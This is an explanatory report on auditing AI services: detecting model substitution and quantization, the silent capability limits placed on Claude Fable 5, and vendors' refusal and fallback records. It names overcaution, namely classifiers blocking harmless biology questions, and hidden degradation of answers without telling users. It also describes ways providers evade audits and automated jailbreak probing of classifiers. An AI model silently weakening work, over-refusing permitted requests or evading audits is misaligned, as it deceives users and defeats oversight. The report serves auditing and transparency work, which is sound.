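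The researchers then audited resellers, which sell access to other companies' models. They flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms, two of them close to the threshold, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models. On platforms with two price levels, the cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed in five of seven cases and the more expensive one in one of seven. A reseller saving money by serving a cheaper model would produce that pattern, but Fang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would require separate evidence.

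### What the tests miss

Cai and colleagues compared several methods on the same problem and found that most could not reliably distinguish a quantized model from the original. They trained classifiers to recognize each model's style, a method earlier researchers had used to tell different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. On quantized and original versions of the same model, the classifiers did no better than chance. Benchmark scores were hardly more useful. On one test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its quantized version scored 77.8 percent.

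Mixing in answers from a substitute model also helped hide the substitution. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized Llama model, MMD's detection rate fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false-alarm rate. A provider that recognizes familiar test questions can also send those to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it tends to miss |
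|---|---|---|
| Asking the name | Access to the service | Other sizes and versions in the same family |
| Style classifier | Thousands of answers from each model | Quantized versions |
| Benchmark scores | Known scores and settings | Quantized versions |
| MMD | Answers from a reference with the same settings | Mild quantization, a small share of replaced answers |
| Rank test | A copy of the genuine model | Most 8-bit versions |
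| KBF | Access to the official API | Quantized versions, some swaps to a better model |

The best method Cai and colleagues tried compares the probabilities the model assigns to each word. It requires a copy of the model and a provider that reveals these probabilities, and in March 2025 Anthropic was not revealing them.

These tests would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault in its early weeks. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF needed between 15 and 55 percent of requests to go to another model before it detected the mixture 95 percent of the time. Anthropic misrouted only 0.8 percent of requests for most of August, and it has not said that the other servers ran a different model. Sticky routing would have made the fault even harder to detect, because an auditor working in one long conversation would probably have gotten either all good answers or mostly bad ones.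 Finding the fault and estimating its size would have required many separate conversations.

### Finding something to compare with

Each of the statistical tests needs a reference that the auditor trusts. For Llama, the reference can be Meta's weights, which anyone can download. For Claude or GPT, the only reference is the official API, so an auditor can check a reseller against it but can't check whether the API itself serves what its owner advertises.

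An auditor can still compare a closed product with itself. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same API as the reference, which tests whether the API has changed. An auditor can also compare platforms. The stray characters of August 2025 did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so an auditor who had sent the same prompts to Anthropic's API and to Bedrock might have seen the difference. Neither comparison would reveal a fault that every platform had from the first day.

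Reference answers also go out of date. Fang and colleagues retested 11 models after 179 days. Ten still matched their original answers, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent. An auditor using the old answers would have accused an honest reseller of GLM-5 of fraud.

A chatbot app is harder to test than an API because the auditor can't see its system prompt or set how random its answers are. Fang and colleagues gave five unchanged models various instructions, randomness settings and background documents. MMD flagged 29 of 30 cases and KBF flagged none. MMD measures changes in the text, which had changed, so those 29 flags are errors only if the auditor is testing whether another model is answering. KBF is the better test for that, while MMD is better for checking whether users are getting different answers.

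A positive result also leaves the reason open. The missing space, the other graphics chip and the hidden prompt all set off a test without any change of model. Claude Code provided a real example in the spring of 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains. Users again complained of worse answers, and Anthropic again found three causes:

- On March 4 it had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, and had told users so in the product.
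- On March 26 it had begun clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug kept clearing it at every later turn.
- On April 16 it had added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to make the code worse.

The first change was an open policy, the second was a fault, and the third was a deliberate instruction that had an effect Anthropic had not expected. A test of Claude Code's answers might have detected any of these changes, but it couldn't have shown which kind it was. Testing Anthropic's API would have detected none of them, because all three were in the software around the model.

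### Testing one topic at a time

Most of these tests mix many kinds of prompts, which can hide a difference that affects only one kind. Gao and colleagues' overall MMD is the average of each prompt's MMD. If a service's answers differ on only one prompt in 25, with an MMD of 1.56 as in the example above, the overall MMD is just 0.06.

Their audit of Llama services shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Three of the 11 services they flagged had passed on Wikipedia text:

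| Service | Wikipedia text | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Llama 3 8B | Passed | Passed | Flagged |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | Passed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Groq, Llama 3.1 8B | Passed | Flagged | Passed |

This isn't evidence that the companies treated code or chat differently on purpose. Gao and colleagues suggest that such tasks may be more sensitive to quantization. Zhu and colleagues found a different pattern: their rank test detected a 4-bit Gemma model 39 percent of the time on chat, 30 percent on mathematics and 14 percent on code. The same change can evidently look large on one topic and small on another, and the topic where it looks largest varies with the model and the test.

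An auditor looking for deliberate routing by topic, of the kind OpenAI used for security work, should use matched controls. For example, one set of prompts could ask for code that stores passwords, and another for code of the same length that stores recipes. The auditor would compare the product's answers to each set with reference answers to the same prompts. If only the password code differed from its reference, a topic rule would explain the difference much better than a general fault would.

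Testing more topics raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten topics and a 5 percent threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of topics, which makes each test stricter and so requires more answers.

KBF's standard questions about boiling points and chromosome counts wouldn't detect a provider that reroutes only security requests, because the advertised model would answer them all. Fang and colleagues warn that routing based on content could make their estimates unrepresentative. An auditor might instead put a few of these questions in the same message as a sensitive request. Some of the factual answers should change if the whole message went to another model, but they should mostly stay the same if the provider had only added an instruction about the sensitive topic. This could separate the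 two explanations, which an auditor couldn't tell apart from the sensitive answers alone. Fang and colleagues haven't tried this, and collecting enough answers would take dozens of messages.

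## The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic placed limits on Claude Fable 5 that made its help on one subject less effective, and did not tell users. A test to identify which model answered would probably have missed these limits, because users still got the model they had chosen.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards.

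### What Anthropic disclosed

The 319-page system card published that day described four new safeguards. Three covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If one of these three flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

The fourth covered "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and chip design for machine learning.

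Anthropic revised the card on June 11, but several writers had already copied the original passage. It stated that the fourth safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model", according to the excerpt that Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced. Anthropic would instead "limit effectiveness" through methods such as these:

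- Prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- Steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which is extra training that adds or changes only a small number of weights.

The words "such as" left room for other methods, and Anthropic didn't specify which it was using. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, preserves a longer excerpt in which Anthropic adds that it expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended one, and that Claude would still respond helpfully.

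Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Although the overall share is tiny, an affected organization might have run into the limits often. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and they used Claude an average amount, about 30 percent of their traffic would have been affected. AI developers probably use Claude far more than average, which would lower that percentage. The estimate counts all affected traffic together, so it doesn't show how often the safeguard caught the wrong people, such as students.

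Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but this was still silent degradation because users had no way to know when they had received a weakened answer. The disclosure was also easy to miss. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's launch announcement listed the three visible safeguards but not the hidden one.

### Two errors in accounts of the episode

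The safeguard against distillation was visible to users, though people often confuse it with the hidden limits, probably because both were aimed at rival developers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that Fable 5 handed some distillation requests to a weaker model, and the original card listed distillation among the safeguards that users could see. Anyone harvesting Fable's answers to train a copy should therefore have seen a notice, but Fable might have given a worse answer without notice when asked to fix the code that trains a new language model.

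The other error concerns the method. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the program "would default to a less capable model" for people building their own AI. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* similarly reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests. But the original card ruled out a change of model. An auditor who relied on these reports might have checked the model's name, found it correct, and wrongly concluded that nothing had happened.

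The early criticism came from people who had read the card, although Engadget's wording also suggests that researchers discovered the limits by using Fable. One of the first critics was Ready, who quoted the passage in *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor* and wrote that it was unexpected in such a document.

### Why Anthropic hid the limits

Anthropic gave several reasons for limiting this kind of help at all. In the card, it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It also said that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical enforcement would apply to the people most willing to break those terms. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limits also protected the lead the United States and its allies hold in advanced chips and the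 software that runs on them.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he thought the measure was far more about Anthropic's competitive position. A heading in the revised card gives this view some support, because it describes the original measures as "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic may have had both commercial and safety motives, and testing Fable's answers couldn't have distinguished between them.

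Anthropic gave technical reasons for the secrecy in a statement that thezvi reproduced. It argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it. It said an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly, which let the company release Fable quickly "with very few false positives".

Probing matters, according to the LessWrong post, because attackers can use it to automate the search for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a safeguard. They change the prompt slightly, see whether the classifier flags it, and keep the changes that help. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published a method of this kind that worked against Anthropic's classifiers. A notice lets the attacker see immediately whether an attempt failed, whereas without one they have to judge whether some code is slightly worse than it should be, which is slow and unreliable. If Anthropic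 shows the notice, it has to block a wider range of requests so that slightly reworded ones don't get through.

This is a good argument for secrecy in general, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that if hidden limits are harder to evade, Anthropic had at least as much reason to hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic made those safeguards visible, and it didn't address the difference in its explanation after the backlash.

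### What critics objected to

Many critics disliked the restriction itself, but the secrecy caused a separate problem, because a weakened answer looks much like an ordinary failure. If Fable writes training code that runs slowly, the user may conclude that the problem is hard, that the prompt was unclear or that Fable isn't very good at this kind of work. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned".

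Hidden mistakes are also unlikely to get fixed. When a visible filter wrongly blocks a harmless request, the user can complain and Anthropic can adjust the filter. The LessWrong post argues that such complaints had improved Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and that silent safeguards would end the complaints because nobody would know what to report. Anthropic could also widen the limits later, and users might notice only that Fable seemed somewhat worse.

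According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that the limits would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. A researcher who tested how well Fable could improve a training pipeline would have got a score that reflected both the model's ability and Anthropic's policy, and could not have separated the two. Any forecast of AI progress based on that score would have been too low.

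The limits could affect people whose requests never triggered them. Much AI safety research involves training or modifying language models. The LessWrong post describes conversations with many friends in the field. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were very hesitant to use Fable. In thezvi's opinion, visibly downgrading ten times as many requests would have done less harm than leaving a much larger group to wonder whether Anthropic had secretly altered their answers.

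That post is nonetheless sympathetic to Anthropic's aims, and it fairly points out in the company's defense that every AI company trains its models in ways that invisibly weaken some answers. Even the developer often does not know the effects of general training, but Anthropic had a system that identified particular requests, so it could have told the users who sent them.

### The reversal

Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic kept the restriction on frontier model development.

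Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible would force it to flag more harmless requests, because people can more easily work around a safeguard they can see. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gave an example. They had asked Fable to check and try to fix some mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and the request went to Opus 4.8. The commenter said that the work was good and that they knew about the switch only because of the notice.

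That comment is evidence that silent limits are hard to notice. The user saw no difference even when a weaker model replaced Fable entirely. This is only one case, and the task may have been easy enough for either model, but a method that kept Fable and made it less effective could have been even harder to spot.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the visible fallback. According to its changelog, an earlier version covered different safeguards, and a later section still refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The three methods and the 0.03 percent estimate no longer appear in the section on new safeguards, so an auditor who downloaded only the current card would miss much of what Anthropic first disclosed.

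### Whether outsiders could have found the limits

No one appears to have published a test that measured the hidden limits, which can't have been available to test for much more than three days. Anthropic began replacing them in the week of the launch, and on June 12 the US government's order led it to suspend Fable 5 for everyone until July 1.

Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether longer use would have exposed the hidden limits. One expected Chinese laboratories to learn to recognize weakened answers after studying the pattern for a few hours. Another doubted this and identified the main difficulty, which is that a laboratory that had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with.

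A general audit would have had little chance of finding the safeguard. The safeguard affected 0.03 percent of traffic, so an auditor sending typical requests would have needed thousands of them to trigger it once, and a single weak answer wouldn't have stood out. An auditor who already suspected a limit on model development would have had a much better chance by sending only requests about that. Anthropic's ban on building competing models was a public clue about where to look.

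Fang and colleagues' boiling-point questions probably wouldn't have helped either, because limits aimed at AI development were unlikely to change Fable's answers about boiling points.

Anthropic's benchmark results wouldn't have revealed much about the hidden limits. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 80. This shows that Fable's safeguards did little harm to ordinary programming, which Anthropic never intended to limit. The card also reports results on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems that includes some machine-learning research, such as designing new training methods. Fable ranked first, ahead of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But a high rank doesn't rule out degradation, because a weakened version of the strongest model can still beat its competitors.

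A badly made limit might have been easier to detect. Anthropic found that early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures" and what it calls apparent distress in Mythos 5. A user who saw such failures only in conversations about training language models would have had a good clue that a limit was in place. Anthropic reports that the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress, but that doesn't establish whether users could notice a difference in the answers.

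### A comparison that could have measured them

Independent evaluators measured the visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks Fable completed alone from the ones Opus 4.8 took over. Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate for the others was 17.6 percent. The evaluators could separate the tasks because Anthropic's coding tool logged each switch. Hidden limits would have left no such record, so an auditor would have had to infer them from the quality of the answers.

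The auditor could have prepared two sets of tasks of similar length and difficulty. The first would involve developing language models, such as finding a fault in software that trains one across hundreds of chips. The second would require similar engineering for another purpose, such as finding a comparable fault in a weather simulation running on as many chips. Automatic tests would check whether each program worked and how fast it ran, because a person reading the code could miss a subtle loss of quality.

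Even carefully matched tasks may differ in difficulty, so the auditor would also give both sets to a reference model. Let F be Fable's success rate and R the reference model's, with m for model-development tasks and e for other engineering. The quantity of interest is

D = (Fₘ − Fₑ) − (Rₘ − Rₑ)

If D is well below zero, Fable loses more on model-development tasks than the reference does. Here is an example with invented scores:

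| Model | Other engineering | Model development | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 80% | 62% | −18 points |
| Reference model | 70% | 66% | −4 points |

The reference model's result suggests the model-development tasks were about four points harder. That leaves 14 points of Fable's drop unexplained, so D is −14.

If every result is independent, D would have a standard error (its typical error from chance) of about nine points with 100 tasks of each kind, so a gap of 14 points could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks of each kind, the standard error would be a little under five points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

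D also combines how often the safeguard triggered with how much it lowered the success rate when it did. If it flagged half of the model-development tasks and lowered the success rate on those by 30 points, the average loss would be 15 points. The auditor couldn't tell this from a safeguard that flagged every task and lowered the success rate by 15 points.

Opus 4.8 would be a reasonable reference model, since Anthropic presented the limits as new to Fable 5, and a model from another company would be a useful second. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so it would be better than either if Anthropic hadn't applied the same limits to it, but few outsiders had access to it.

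A real difference still wouldn't prove that Anthropic had weakened the answers. Compared with the reference model, Fable might just be worse at training code than at other engineering. To test this, the auditor could give Fable the same code twice, described once as part of a new language model and once as part of a weather-forecasting model. Worse results under the first description would be hard to explain by a lack of skill. Equal results would be less informative, because the code itself might trigger the safeguard in both cases.

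After Anthropic's reversal, anyone who had saved Fable's answers from the first two days could have run another check. Once the notices appeared, they could have sent the same requests again to see which were flagged, then compared the saved answers to those requests with the saved answers to the rest. The new classifier was broader, so some of the flagged requests would have received full help the first time, and the comparison would probably have underestimated the effect of the hidden limits.

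These tests are much easier to design after reading the original card. Before the card came out, an auditor who found a 14-point gap would have had to consider many possible causes, including uneven training. Once the card had identified the cause, the auditor would have needed a test only to measure the effect.

### Harmless questions about biology

The visible safeguards were much easier to investigate. On June 10, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5, "What is protein?" and received a notice that Opus 4.8 would answer instead. One message was enough to show that the biology filter was catching schoolbook questions. By the time the article came out, Fable was answering the same question normally, which could have been due to an adjusted filter or an inconsistent one.

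Vals AI, a company that tests models, found the same problem on a larger scale. It reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had blocked, but 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted those blocks as failures. The lower score moved Fable from second place to 94th. The gap implies that about 38 percent of the test consisted of questions that the filters blocked and Opus then answered correctly.

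A lack of scientific ability is a very poor explanation for Fable's lower score, because Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 94.1 percent on the same test in Anthropic's evaluation. The refusal notices are direct evidence that the filter lowered the score.

The block on "What is protein?" was only partly a mistake, because Anthropic had accepted such errors in advance, as it had with the safety margin in its cybersecurity classifiers. In August it acknowledged that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", because a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

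On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its testing. Staff had rewritten the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in more detail and asking outside experts for comments. They then retrained it on new examples made from those rules. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now see far fewer notices. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so Fable remains unsuitable for much professional research.

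The 85 percent figure is Anthropic's own and covers all biology fallbacks, not just the mistaken ones. Outsiders can roughly check the change by sending the same harmless questions before and after an update and counting the notices. They would need a separate list of questions for each subject, because the filters haven't all changed in the same direction. When Fable returned on July 1, Anthropic had made its cybersecurity classifier stricter and warned that it would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

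## What vendors disclose about refusals and rerouting

Anthropic has made Fable 5's limits visible, so a developer whose request triggers one now receives a written record of it. Such a record may let an auditor learn from one request what would otherwise take hundreds. But vendors' records differ a lot, and some are easy to misread.

### One refusal from Anthropic's API

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* includes a sample response in which Fable 5 declines a request. The response has HTTP status 200, the code for success, and its content is empty. Its stop reason, which records why the model stopped, is "refusal", and its category is "cyber".

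The stop reason alone makes several causes unlikely. Anthropic returns an error instead of a stop reason if a server fails or a customer exceeds a usage limit, and a model that didn't know the answer would normally still write something.

Because a refusal returns a success code, software that counts only errors will miss every refusal. In a batch, where a developer submits many requests together, a refused request has the result "succeeded". A company could therefore tell an auditor in good faith that its chatbot had no errors on a day when the chatbot refused hundreds of questions.

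The category identifies the policy area. Anthropic uses five, and charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing:

| Category | What the request might involve | Charge if there was no output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or ways to exploit software flaws | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Building competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Copying the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
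| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic applies the charges where its false positive rates are lowest, by its own measurements as of September 2026, so a "cyber" refusal is more likely to be a false positive than a "bio" one. The category can't show whether a particular refusal was a false positive, so an auditor still needs matched controls.

The category is sometimes null (empty). Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value for refusals that don't fit a named category, so it doesn't indicate a fault. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) also states that the model's own decision to decline has the same stop reason as a classifier's block. An auditor who sees a null category therefore may not be able to tell which part of the system refused, or why.

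A missing refusal code is only weak evidence that nothing was withheld, because a response that deflects a question in ordinary prose may have the same stop reason as one that answers it.

Developers can ask Anthropic to retry refused requests on another model. In the guide's second example, Fable 5 declines and Opus 4.8 answers:

| Part of the response | Value | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
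| Model field | Opus 4.8 | Opus produced the final answer |
| Fallback block | From Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, with the trigger "cyber" | A refusal caused the change of model |
| First attempt | Fable 5, no output tokens | Fable wrote nothing before the refusal |
| Second attempt | Opus 4.8, 264 output tokens | Opus wrote the whole answer |

This is documented policy routing. Only a classifier's refusal can start the retry, so an overloaded server is not a possible explanation.

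If the first attempt had produced 80 tokens, the classifier might have been reacting to Fable's answer rather than the question. The token count may be the only trace of that, because Anthropic leaves out the unfinished text unless the developer is streaming the answer (receiving it as the model writes it). With streaming, Opus continues from where Fable stopped, so the user gets one answer written by two models. A statistical test of which model wrote it could give a confusing result.

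Later messages in the conversation are easier to misinterpret, because Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over and sends them straight to it. The responses have no fallback block, since no model declined. The auditor has to check the list of attempts, which will contain a fallback entry for Opus and no entry for Fable.

Suppose a user asks about malware and then about baking bread, and Opus answers both questions. The second answer shows only that something earlier in the conversation caused a refusal. An auditor who counted every answer from Opus as a flagged request would wrongly conclude that the classifier had flagged the question about bread.

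Anthropic recognizes the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its text, and applies the memory across a customer's whole organization. Two identical test conversations might therefore count as the same one, so auditors who repeat a test should probably wait more than an hour between runs or vary the opening.

These records have also changed since June. On Fable 5's launch day, Bricken and colleagues listed only three categories, not including "frontier_llm", which fits Anthropic's original plan to hide that safeguard. They also wrote that when a refusal came before any output during streaming, the retry happened "invisibly". In the current guide, such a response starts with a fallback block. An auditor checking old logs needs the documentation from the date of those logs.

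### Errors and codes from other vendors

OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error resembles Anthropic's "cyber" category but can mean something different. For most organizations, OpenAI returns the error after temporarily revoking access to the model because suspicious activity passed a threshold. A harmless request may therefore receive the error because of the account's history.

OpenAI also checks individual requests from organizations with "zero data retention", an arrangement that limits what it stores. For these organizations, the same code can mean that one request looked suspicious, not that the account is restricted. An auditor can try to tell which by sending an unrelated, harmless request straight afterward. If that request gets the error too, the restriction is probably on the account.

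An auditor may be testing a product that runs on someone else's account. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier, a code for each end user, to every request. This lets OpenAI cut off one user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organization, so a patient using a clinic's chatbot could lose access because of a stranger's questions.

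Another OpenAI guide describes less explicit signals. OpenAI may delay a streamed answer while it runs extra checks, and if a check fails, the answer never starts. An outsider could easily mistake this for a dropped connection. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user broke its rules, it blocks that user's identifier, and every later request gets an "identifier blocked" error, regardless of subject.

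Google's Gemini API has separate codes for a blocked prompt and an interrupted answer. Some codes are unrelated to content rules. For example, one means that the answer reached its maximum length, and another means that the language is unsupported, which is a form of incapacity. This makes Google's list unusually useful for telling whether a content rule or a technical limit stopped the answer, except when the code is "OTHER".

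DeepSeek's API documentation has listed separate codes for answers cut off by a content filter and answers interrupted because the servers ran short of resources. An auditor can use these codes to tell a deliberate block from a fault, but the filter code doesn't show which subject is forbidden.

| Vendor | What a developer receives | Reason included | Record of a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
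| Anthropic | A normal response with the stop reason "refusal" | One of five categories, or null | Both models' names, if the developer has set up fallback |
| OpenAI | An error, or a stream that never starts | "cyber_policy" or "identifier blocked" | In Codex, a notice and the model field |
| Google | A block or finish code | Safety, blocklist, length, language, "OTHER" and several more | Not part of these codes |
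| DeepSeek | A finish code | "content_filter", without a subject | Not part of these codes |

### What users see in the apps

In Claude's apps, Anthropic shows a notice when the model changes and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation instead.

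People who use Claude through another company's product may see none of these disclosures, because that company decides what to display. Audits often work best with both Anthropic's app and its API. The app shows what ordinary users experience, and the API gives the reason, though the two may have different system prompts.

According to Anthropic's help page, Opus 5.5 has a classifier for frontier model development and Opus 5 does not. If Opus 5.5 reroutes a request about chip software and Opus 5 answers the same request, the classifier is the likely explanation.

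OpenAI's app messages have varied in how much they reveal. An earlier OpenAI help page lists "This content can't be shown", which could have almost any cause. It also lists the older wording "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which points to the account's history. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher quoted a longer notice that mentioned biological research and invited eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access. The researcher was getting the notice even when debugging code.

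Even a specific notice isn't an accusation. OpenAI explains that an additional check doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation.

OpenAI promised on the earlier page that the button for retrying with a faster model would not "silently switch models", but the promise covers only that button. Vaughan (2026) wrote in July that Codex still sent some high-risk requests from GPT-5.6 Sol to the much older GPT-5.2. Both could be true if OpenAI had kept the older rerouting alongside the new check. The model field, which Vaughan had earlier recommended checking, would show whether a given request was rerouted.

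Apps sometimes offer a choice that the API doesn't, such as OpenAI's option to review an agent's flagged action. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's monitors can also flag work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* describes stored alerts with a time and a type, such as a possibly unintended data transfer. These alerts could help developers explain why an agent stopped halfway through a task.

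Some changes appear only in release notes. According to a February 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company deliberately reduced the thinking time of two GPT-5.2 Thinking settings on January 10 because users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally reduced the thinking time of a third setting, Extended, which OpenAI restored on February 4. Someone who noticed worse answers in January could have been seeing either the deliberate change or the mistake, depending on which setting they used, and knowing the correct model name wouldn't have helped them tell which, since the model had not changed.

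According to the notes, from October 3, 2025, OpenAI sent messages showing distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. GPT-5 Instant also answered ordinary questions, so an auditor could no longer infer from its name on a reply that a safety check had rerouted the message.

### How evaluation software records refusals

Researchers who test models on hundreds of tasks rarely read every response. Many use Inspect, free evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect records refusals and switches from one model to another.

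By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary output. The task usually gets a score of zero, which UK AISI calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The logs still contain the refusal, with the stop reason "content_filter" and the category if there is one, but the final score doesn't show it.

Evaluators can instead have Inspect raise an error for each refusal. On its own, this setting stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal, so they usually need a second setting that lets the other tasks continue. A model that grades the answers may also refuse, and evaluators can set a separate rule for it.

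If evaluators turn on fallback, Inspect records the requested model, the model that answered and the number of switches for each task. It also records later messages that went straight to the fallback model, even though Anthropic adds no fallback block to them.

The settings can change a score considerably. Let f be the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, p the main model's success rate on the rest, and q the fallback model's success rate on the flagged tasks. If refusals count as failures, the score is (1 − f)p. If the fallback model answers the flagged tasks instead, the score is (1 − f)p + fq.

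Suppose the classifiers flag 20 of 100 tasks. Fable solves 60 of the other 80, and Opus solves ten of the flagged ones.

| Method | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 60% | Fable as a user without fallback would experience it |
| Let Opus answer flagged tasks | 70% | The two models working together |
| Leave out flagged tasks | 75% | Fable's ability on the tasks it attempted |

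All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. A rival that solved 65 of the tasks would rank above or below Fable depending on the method. The 75 percent figure applies to the full set only if the flagged tasks were about as hard as the others, and classifiers may well flag the harder ones. Vals AI's two scores for Fable on science questions are very different because one uses the first method and the other uses the second.

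A researcher who saved only the name of the requested model, with no record of fallbacks, would make a different mistake and publish the 70 percent as Fable's own score. Bricken and colleagues warn developers about this error. A long task can mix the models' work even more finely, because a program may run several agents at once and only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the weaker model.

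The platform can change the result too. Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure, Inspect ignores the option and displays a warning. In the example above, if the same classifiers ran on both platforms, the same command would give 70 percent through Anthropic and 60 percent through Amazon. Someone who overlooked the warning might conclude that Amazon was serving a worse model.

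According to UK AISI, Anthropic's API doesn't report the category of a refusal once a fallback model has answered. Anthropic's June guide didn't include the category in the fallback block, but the current guide does. Anthropic has probably added it since June, and an auditor can check by reading a raw response.

### Published rules for the models' behavior

Error codes cover what filters do. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents describing how their models should behave, including when they withhold help.

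The October 27, 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to be explicit when they can't carry out an instruction. It also tells them not to lie by omission, which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In the October edition, the rule against lying by omission is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, OpenAI counts "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as the right answer. In another example, a recipe app responds to a question about sports with "My area of expertise is culinary recipes and advice." OpenAI considers this good behavior, although the model could probably discuss sports and a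 user may mistake the rule for an inability.

OpenAI wants people who use its own consumer products to have "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind the model's behavior. It encourages other companies to offer the same transparency but doesn't require it.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude may decline part of a task and keep its reasons private, but it should make clear that it isn't fully helping. It shouldn't hand over deliberately weak work as if it were its best. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even when an operator's instructions prevent it from explaining why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

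Fable 5's hidden limits exposed a gap in this rule, because the constitution covers what Claude chooses to write and Anthropic planned, among other methods, to change the model's internal calculations from outside. Claude could have followed the constitution and still given a weakened answer, with no way to warn the user.

Auditors can use a vendor's published rules as evidence of intent. OpenAI lists "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" as a wrong answer to a question about Tiananmen Square, and it rejects a reply in which the model claims it cannot criticize OpenAI. If ChatGPT gave either reply, the cause would more likely be a training failure, a misfire or someone else's instruction than OpenAI's intent. If it refused to print a whole novel, the rules would show that OpenAI wanted the refusal.

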